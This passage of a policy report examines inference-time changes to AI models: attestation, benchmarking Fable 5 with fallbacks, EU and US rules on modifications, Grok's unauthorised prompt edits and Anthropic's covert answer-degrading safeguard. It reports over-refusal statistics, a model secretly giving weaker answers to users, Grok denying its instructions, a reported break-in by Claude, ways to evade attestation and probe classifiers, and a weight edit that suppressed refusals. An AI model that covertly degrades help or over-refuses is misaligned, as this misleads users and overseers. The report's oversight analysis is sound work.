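R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is a hash function, K is the signing key and t is the time. The hashes cover the weights θ, the intervention policy I, the sampling settings S and the server's code C. The auditor checks the signature and compares each hash with that of the version already reviewed. If H(I) matches the hash of the file containing log 0.5 and log 1.75, the auditor knows that the operator was using that adjustment. The operator can show the files only to the auditor.

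This formula has no separate entry for the system prompt or the retrieval index, though a broader manifest that Camargo proposes covers both. Under the narrower version, an operator could attest an empty intervention policy and move the preference for brand B into the prompt. The statement also covers a moment in time, so tracing a single answer would require adding the hashes of that question and answer. Even a complete attestation shows only that the declared configuration ran, so someone still has to judge whether that configuration was fair or legal.

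*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when a model runs. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them commercially. But the ratings assume that the operator cooperates, and a hostile operator might subvert the attestation or lie about which model is running. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

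### Benchmarking Claude Fable 5

Independent testers faced a milder form of this problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. They knew about the fallback to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic had disclosed it, but they still had to work out which model had produced each answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs and match events to tasks. Customers who called the model from their own software received a refusal by default and could retry the question on Opus 4.8.

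A tester could therefore measure the service as customers would experience it, with Opus 4.8 answering when Fable 5 refuses, or try to measure Fable 5 alone. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company chose the fallback because Fable 5 refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had supplied about two fifths of the correct answers in the higher GPQA Diamond score.

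Neither number accurately measures the model's ability in science, because the higher one includes another model's work and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong answers. Leaving out the blocked questions could also skew the result, since the classifiers select questions by subject and the remaining ones may be easier or harder. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, dealt with this by comparing models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over, the pass rate was 17.6%.

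Testing the same weights without the filters might have separated the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. Mythos 5 was the closest to an unfiltered version, but independent testers had no access to it. Its scores would also have been for a system that most customers can't buy.

The measured frequency of fallbacks depends on what is counted. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before release, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, while Anthropic had stated that they occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, since the benchmark contains more science questions than ordinary use. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported in September that fallbacks produced about 4% of output tokens. Because sessions, tasks and tokens are different units, these figures do not show whether fallbacks became rarer.

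Average rates can also hide a large effect in one field. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that on SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Counting these as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, or from 60 solved tasks to 28. The same rule lowered the overall index by only about one percentage point.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it under the same name with additional safeguards. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, tested both versions. The score for diagnosing software faults from operating data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while a related score for connecting software systems fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Results on a separate benchmark of office work were almost the same. Mercor attributes the drop to the safeguards, which is plausible because it was concentrated in one kind of task. A count of fallbacks per task would be better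 evidence, since a stricter filter and a change to the model could both lower the scores. Benchmark results for a hosted model should therefore include the date and fallback rate as well as the model's name.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and certain systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Wide use alone does not make a general chatbot or programming assistant high-risk.

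Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the sale by the provider (the company that puts its name on the system), and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor how it works. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, the provider under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and the deployer under Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*). Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documents they already maintain under financial law.

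Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The list does not include the model version, the prompt or the classifier's cutoff. The article's wider purposes may well require some of these, but the provider chooses which fields to log. The article does not require anyone to be able to reproduce an output.

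The duties to keep logs cover only the logs each party controls. A bank that uses a hosted model may have its prompts and the answers, while the provider has the classifier scores and the routing record. Both could meet their obligations without either having a complete log entry.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original rules were due to apply. Systems already on the market by the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

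Companies may need the extra time. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most medium-sized companies have rules on how long to keep data but often cannot prove that these rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Privacy and customers who forbid retention

A log that can be used to explain an answer contains whatever the user typed, which may include a diagnosis, a salary or a company's source code. Articles 19 and 26(6) allow for exceptions under data protection law, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. Anyone who wants to govern AI through interventions has to accept this effect on privacy or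 limit what the logs contain.

Some customers refuse to have their text stored at all. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models that are at least as capable. The company says it uses the data to deal with misuse and not to train models. The ARC Prize Foundation tests abstract reasoning with secret puzzles, which would lose their value if they leaked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 under these terms, so the public lacks that independent measurement of the model.

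Short retention also limits what an investigator can find. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the relevant ones would have been gone by the time it discovered the false tip in Philadelphia. Even six months would have been too short for the break-in of January 2026.

A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of a log entry longer than others. The manifest hash, classifier score, fallback and test group reveal little about the user and take up little space, so the developer can keep them for years and delete the text after a month. The remaining fields would still show how many requests a faulty filter affected, but not what the answers contained.

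Alternatively, the customer can keep the text. With each answer, the provider returns a signed record containing hashes of the configuration and the conversation. In a dispute, the customer produces the conversation and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A plain hash protects short messages weakly, because someone could hash likely messages until one matched. The software should therefore mix in a secret random value before hashing and give that value to the customer. The provider can no longer search past conversations for unreported harm. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for further break-ins only because it had kept them.

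## Which changes the law treats as needing fresh approval

A record of changes can also settle whether a change to an AI system legally requires a new assessment. Under the EU AI Act, the answer for a high-risk system depends on whether the provider planned the change in advance and on what the change does, not on whether the developer changed the weights or the deployment configuration. In the United States, the rules vary by sector and state, and some do not cover the newest kinds of AI.

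### The EU test of substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43(2), providers can do this themselves, without an outside body, for hiring tools and most other uses listed in Annex III. Fresh approval of a hiring tool therefore usually means that the provider repeats its own assessment.

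Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the definition in Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* reproduces, this is a change made after the system goes on sale or into use. The provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. In symbols:

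S = ¬F ∧ (C ∨ P)

The law treats a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Even a one-word change can meet this test if it was unforeseen. A complete retraining does not meet it if the provider planned and assessed the retraining beforehand.

Article 43(4) also expressly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A tool whose prompt people edit by hand may not count as one that "continues to learn". But the vendor doesn't need this exception if the initial assessment already covered the edit, because the general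 definition excludes all foreseen changes.

In a new assessment, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules cited by CERRE. A vendor with test results for each component can show which ones it thinks still apply. But because components interact, it may have to run the whole system again to prove that an aspect is unaffected.

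### Four changes to a hiring tool

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. In a hypothetical case, a vendor builds such a tool on a general language model and sells it to a retailer. The model scores each CV from 0 to 100, and every candidate who scores at least 70 reaches the shortlist.

A reworded prompt is routine if it only changes the layout of the model's explanations. If the vendor replaces "relevant experience" with "recent, uninterrupted experience", applicants who took parental leave may score lower, which could affect compliance. Rewording can also change the system's purpose, for instance if the new prompt tells the model to rank existing staff for promotion. CERRE describes a retailer that makes this change, feeds in staff performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings. It considers the three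 changes together likely to be substantial.

Lowering the shortlist threshold lets more people through, but it can also put women at a greater disadvantage relative to men. Suppose that 20% of men and 16% of women score at least 70, while 30% of men and 21% of women score at least 60. Moving the threshold from 70 to 60 shortlists more women, but their chance of being shortlisted relative to men's falls from 16/20 = 0.80 to 21/30 = 0.70. CERRE uses a lower cut-off as an example of how a system's risks can shift with no change to its code or training data. The Act sets no ratio at which such a shift becomes substantial.

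Under Article 25(1)(b), a customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the duty to assess it. The retailer could therefore take on a vendor's obligations by changing the threshold on a settings page. If the vendor had assessed every threshold from 55 to 80 and documented that range, the retailer could change the threshold within it without this risk.

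A new safeguard classifier might check CVs for hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and send suspicious ones to a person. This should make the tool more robust, but the definition covers any unforeseen change that affects compliance, without distinguishing good effects from bad. CERRE proposes that guidelines focus on new or increased risks, as the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act does for software updates. By that standard the classifier is probably routine, unless it also delays applicants from certain groups, for example by flagging CVs written with translation software.

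Replacing the base model is the most likely of the four changes to count as substantial. In CERRE's example, the vendor installs a newer general-purpose model that significantly changes the tool's accuracy, and whether the change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. The old test results for the prompt and the threshold also no longer apply. If a vendor uses a moving alias instead of a pinned version, its supplier could replace the base model without the vendor noticing that the tool may need a new assessment.

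| Change | Likely result if unplanned | What the vendor could settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Routine, unless scores or purpose shift | A set of approved wordings |
| Lower threshold | Uncertain | A tested range, with limits on differences between groups |
| New safeguard classifier | Routine, unless it creates a new risk | A maximum rate of false alarms for each group |
| Replaced base model | Substantial if accuracy or bias changes significantly | Tests that any replacement must pass |

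### One update can upset another system

The test covers one system at a time, so it can miss faults that arise between systems. CERRE describes a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences a second system, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The fourth uses the third system's output to allocate beds.

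The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patient data, following a plan that its assessment covered, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. If the ward system uses tight alarm limits only for scores of 10% or more, an elderly patient whose score falls from 12% to 9% now gets looser limits. The ward system's vendor tested those looser limits on patients who scored below 10% on the old scale, so the system may miss a deterioration in this patient that it would have caught before, even though nobody has changed it.

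The update is probably not a substantial modification of the risk model, and CERRE finds it unclear who should be responsible for the combined effect. It also finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A hospital can protect itself by recording which version of the risk model it used when testing each of the other systems, and by testing them together before it accepts an update.

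A long series of small updates creates a similar gap. For example, Akhtyamov's admission gate allows each edit to make up to 0.5% of correct decisions wrong, so twenty edits could make roughly 10% wrong. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would create extra work. It otherwise wants routine updates left outside the regime. That position is reasonable, but several companies with an interest in frequent updates, including Apple and Microsoft, gave CERRE's project support or input.

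### Testing an unapproved version on the public

The legal status of an A/B test is uncertain when the new version has not been through an assessment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the vendor gives 5% of applicants a new version of its hiring tool, CERRE explains, an authority could regard this either as research on the new version or as the release of a modified system. Under the second reading, the vendor could need a new assessment before starting the test.

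Article 60 offers a regulated alternative for high-risk systems. It requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities, the informed consent of the people affected, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In a test of a hiring system, applicants would have to agree to take part, and the retailer would have to be able to reconsider anyone the new version rejected. Meeting these conditions takes far longer than sending a small share of traffic to a new prompt. A vendor that planned and assessed the change in advance has a stronger case for an ordinary staged release.

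CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. It asks the Commission to explain how A/B tests, private previews and public comparison sites fit the exemption, and to make sure tests do not harm people.

### Application dates and missing guidelines

Under the 2026 amendments, these rules do not take effect until December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products, so no authority has yet applied them to a hiring tool.

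The test of substantial modification will also determine whether many older tools come under the Act. They do so only if their design later changes significantly, which Recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor might therefore avoid changing an old hiring tool, even to make it fairer, to keep it outside the Act.

The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Article 96 sets no deadline for them. The Commission planned them for 2026 in its programme, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and in June CERRE still described them as forthcoming. Related documents have run late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that a draft on which systems count as high-risk was due on 2 February, and the Commission took comments on it until 23 June. European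 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management, out of those meant to help providers show compliance. Vendors have to draw up their plans for future changes without knowing how authorities will interpret "substantial modification".

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable ones must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale dangers to public health and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider too.

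As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, the basic criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as an indication of such a change:

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

A company that exceeds this threshold becomes a provider, with duties relating to the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too.

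The threshold of one-third of the original training compute is very high. Full fine-tuning needs about as much compute per token as the original training, so the ratio of compute is roughly the ratio of tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tunes it on 10 million. The customer uses less than a millionth of the original compute and would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Adding a new prompt, filter or document collection does not train the model, so the ratio is zero.

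Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that compute is a poor measure of risk. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model's behaviour changes widely and unexpectedly, and the compute needed to add a prompt, filter or retrieval system has no relation to the danger. Afdideh and colleagues apply the objection to activation steering and to knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model. For example, Glass and colleagues suppressed refusals with a weight edit that took far less than a third of the original training compute.

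Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured search for what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or found a major new risk. They consider most new system prompts insubstantial changes, except those that tell a model to produce hate speech, deceive people or violate privacy. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive would not count as a substantial change, but retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files might.

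Hacker and Holweg exclude harms that other law handles better. In one of their examples, an assistant for factory maintenance uses outdated manuals, and workers get hurt. Checking the model's answers against the manuals would reveal no error, because the manuals themselves are wrong. They would leave this case to liability law, which gives the company a reason to choose the right documents.

Their test would catch dangerous changes that take too little compute to meet the threshold, but it is less predictable, since reviewers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a major risk. The threshold can also be hard to apply. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) note that a customer may not know how much compute the original training used. They add that the threshold is only indicative, so a modification that used little compute could still make someone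 a provider if it changed the model enough. This partly answers Hacker and Holweg, who were criticising the proposal that preceded the final guidelines.

Endal and colleagues describe two companies that added prompts and retrieval to existing models. One sold a platform of chatbots based on GPT-4, and the other, Unique AI, built agents for banks and insurers. With help from professional advisers, both concluded that they had not become providers of the underlying model, but no regulator has confirmed these conclusions.

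Orrick identifies two further gaps in the guidelines. They do not specify whether successive modifications add up, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. They also do not specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider is. The provider may not know about the change, because the Act does not require the customer to report it, so Orrick recommends contracts that require such reports and give the provider a right to audit.

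A prompt can bring someone under the rules for high-risk systems even if it leaves them outside the rules for models. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. On their reading, writing a prompt can create heavier duties than fine-tuning a model. CERRE is less sure about staff who only use a chatbot to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn a great many users into providers.

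### US rules for medical devices and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve changes to medical devices in advance. A device's maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

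Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining twice a year on images from new hospitals, provided the software still finds at least 92% of fractures in every age group. The company cannot release a retrained model under the plan if it finds 94% of fractures overall but only 90% in patients over 80. A version that meets this condition needs no new application, even if all its weights have changed.

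The FDA reviews such a plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own. But outside review does not guarantee a complete record. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found past and current FDA submissions persistently omitted technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and changes to it.

American bank supervisors no longer use the same guidance for all models. Akhtyamov reports that on 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk since 2011, with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. They also announced that they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. The new guidance still applies when a bank retrains a conventional credit-scoring model, but no supervisory template sets out how to approve a rewritten prompt for an AI agent that drafts credit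 decisions. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply in that case.

Akhtyamov sees the gap as a reason to confine an agent's changes to a versioned configuration that is tested before each release. That may be sensible, but a bank cannot infer from an exclusion what supervisors will accept later. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the guidance does not endorse the design and that no examiner has reviewed it.

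### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The law does not require developers to get permission before deploying a model, but they must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified". If a developer loosened the biology filter on an otherwise unchanged model, the compute total would stay the same, and the developer would have to judge for itself whether a new report was due.

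Incident-reporting duties apply whether the fault is in the weights or the configuration. California gives developers 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California defines critical safety incidents as grave events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify.

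Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual auditor can examine how a company approves changes, but needs good records to find short-lived ones, such as the length limit in Claude Code's prompt, which was live for only four days.

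The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could change how companies manage inference-time controls if they require companies to test and record changes to prompts and filters as well as new models.

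### Whether a rollback meets the duty to correct

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

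A rollback can bring a system back into conformity if the restored version complies and reaches every customer. Suppose version 9 of the hiring tool complied and version 10 has the prompt that penalises parental leave. Restoring all of version 9 corrects the tool. If the vendor restores only the old prompt and keeps a newer base model, nobody has assessed that combination, and it may itself be a substantial modification. If version 9 had the same bias, the vendor has to repair the tool or disable it.

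A successful rollback meets only part of Article 20, because the vendor still has to inform its customers and, where there is a risk to people, find the cause. It does not help applicants whom version 10 wrongly rejected, so the retailer would have to find them in its records and score them again. Restoring an earlier version also cannot satisfy an order to delete data or a model.

The vendor should also keep an exact copy of version 10, because a rollback that overwrote the faulty prompt might destroy evidence of what caused an incident. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify.

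The duty to act begins when the provider has reason to suspect a fault, which may be well before it decides to roll back. Anthropic had stored evidence of one break-in by Claude for about seven months before it identified the incident. If a provider of high-risk AI did the same, an authority might argue that the provider had reason to act much earlier, in which case being able to restore a prompt in minutes would be a poor defence.

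### Interventions are easier to plan

For high-risk systems in the EU and medical devices in the United States, the law treats planned and documented changes more leniently than unplanned ones, whichever part of the system they affect. The main exception is the one-third rule. Because it measures training compute, it gives changes to prompts, filters and steering vectors an advantage that has little to do with their risks.

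Interventions still benefit indirectly, because a provider can often list the possible changes in advance. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool allows whole-number thresholds from 55 to 80, three approved prompts, and a safeguard classifier that is on or off. That makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 configurations, which the vendor can test before the first sale. Nobody can list the weights that next year's retraining will produce, so a plan for retraining has to specify the procedure and the tests instead. A plan for a prompt that staff or an AI agent can rewrite freely has to do the same.

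Akhtyamov proposes putting the permitted edits and the rule for accepting them into the technical documentation, so that later edits count as predetermined under Article 43(4). This fits the text of the Act well, but it is one researcher's reading. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to draw the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but avoids reassessments later, provided the tests cover everything it allows. Akhtyamov's design would not yet be enough for a hiring tool, because it has no way to monitor bias and its simulated data contained no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity.

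## Unauthorised and undisclosed changes

Rules for planned and documented changes depend on the provider knowing about every change and not hiding any. But someone can make an intervention without the provider's knowledge, or the provider can hide one, for the same reasons that interventions are quick to correct. One person can edit a prompt in minutes, with no training run for colleagues to notice. The software also assembles the model's input separately for each request, so a change can affect a few chosen users without altering anyone else's answers.

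### Grok's prompt in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, admitted this the next day in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that whoever made it had bypassed its prompt review process.

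Users noticed the change to Grok because it raised the same topic in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes people who asked about a baseball player's salary, or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim. When CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the claim, it answered no. It later told another user that a rogue employee had altered its prompt. Neither answer is good evidence, because a model has no record of who edits its instructions. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have mistaken the replies for ordinary bias, and the problem might have continued for months.

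xAI rolled the change back, as the Future of Life Institute recorded, but its statement gave no time for this, no names and no copy of the offending text. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long users were exposed. It was also the second such case in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who, in a post Willison quotes, had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

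After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

### How far xAI kept its promises

The monitoring team was tested within eight weeks. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other program code restored a set of old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Either the team missed the posts for most of that time or it couldn't act on them quickly.

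Publishing the prompts didn't prevent this failure either. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had openly added an instruction over the preceding holiday weekend that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI instead blamed the old instructions, and the line it quoted from them was missing from its published history. The new instruction and the old ones may both have contributed. Readers learn little from a public prompt file if program code can insert instructions that the file doesn't contain.

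xAI did publish prompts for several months. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found files for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and even the text xAI places before requests from outside developers. The last update to that repository dates from the same month. The company has since released new models, including Grok 4.6, which it put on the EU market on 12 August 2026 according to SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). It is unlikely that none of them needed a new prompt. In July 2026 the company released the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, with the system prompt included, but Willison (2026) found only a single commit and therefore no record of earlier changes.

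xAI kept its promise to publish for about six months and then apparently let it lapse. Outsiders can't judge whether the review process became stricter. The EU's AI Office may be able to see more, because xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes a measure in that chapter that has developers include the system prompt in a report on each model. These reports go to the AI Office, so signing the code doesn't oblige xAI to publish the prompt.

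### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic itself decided to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling the users who received them. If a request concerned frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less helpfully. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 June 2026 in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards.

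Willison (2026) copied the original paragraph, which lists prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes adapters) as ways to degrade the model deliberately. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that rule against those most willing to break it. Degrading the model proved difficult because early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by what Anthropic called apparent distress in the model, though the launched version did not increase such signs.

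Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An outsider sampling requests at random from all traffic would need about 3/0.0003 = 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The outsider would then have to recognise that a plausible answer had been deliberately weakened. A customer who never worked on AI development could use the model for years without encountering the safeguard.

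Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that under Anthropic's constitution, the document that guides Claude's training, Claude should be open about any way in which it is not helping fully. The hidden safeguard plausibly made the deployed system do the opposite. In the notation used earlier, the constitution describes what Anthropic wants from the weights θ, but users receive f(θ, c). The AI Safety Index, which collected evidence up to 3 June, praised Anthropic for publishing its behaviour rules and system prompts, but six days later neither disclosed the safeguard.

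### Objections and reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the covert limits from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to a leading research tool "in an under the table fashion". Former White House adviser Dean Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about medical research that depends on AI.

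Some of these objections concern the secrecy and others the restriction itself. Howard's objection is to the restriction, and applies equally to a visible refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued by contrast that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models with Fable 5, but that hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake.

Within two days Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers calling the model from their own software would get a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction, which Willison (2026) would have preferred it to drop.

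Anthropic made this correction very quickly because it could replace the safeguard without retraining the model. But the two days measure only how long Anthropic took to respond to criticism, and the critics knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Without that disclosure, detection could have taken months or never happened. Anyone who had already received a weakened answer also had no warning to check it.

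A smaller problem is that the revised card's section on new safeguards no longer lists the original methods, and a later passage mentions only "runtime modification". The changelog for 11 June does record that Anthropic replaced the safeguard and its description, which is more than many companies would do, but readers who want the old wording have to find an earlier copy or a quotation such as Willison's.

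### Are visible safeguards easier to defeat?

In its announcement, Anthropic gave a practical reason for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to spend time making it robust before release. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

Hiding a safeguard does make it harder to probe, within limits. Suppose that 2% of reworded requests slip past a classifier, so an attacker needs 50 attempts on average. If users are notified each time the safeguard acts, the attacker can easily tell which attempt succeeded. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has about 50 plausible answers and doesn't know which one is sound. If each takes a day of experiments to check, the search takes about seven weeks instead of an afternoon. Hiding the safeguard helps less when answers are easy to check, such as a short program that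 either runs or crashes.

Keeping a safeguard secret also hides its mistakes. If a student's harmless question is visibly blocked, the student can complain and the developer can correct the classifier. But if the student just gets a worse answer, both the student and the developer may not notice the mistake. Anthropic therefore based its statement that there were very few false positives on its own measurements, without user complaints to check them against.

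Anthropic's other safeguards on Fable 5 are evidence that a visible filter can be strong. Users can see when the cybersecurity safeguards act, yet the company judged them extremely difficult to break after testing by its own staff and outsiders. The drawback is that they block more legitimate work. Anthropic warned that users might meet more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, and Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch.

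A developer can be open with users without publishing everything about a safeguard. It can announce which subjects the safeguard covers and notify users each time the safeguard acts, while keeping the classifier's cutoff and training examples secret. These notices make it possible to probe the safeguard, but the probing is recorded in the logs, so the developer can also watch for accounts that send dozens of variations on a blocked request.

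### Proposals for controlling live changes

The Grok and Fable 5 cases call for different remedies. xAI needed to stop a change it had not approved, whereas Anthropic had approved the change to Fable 5.

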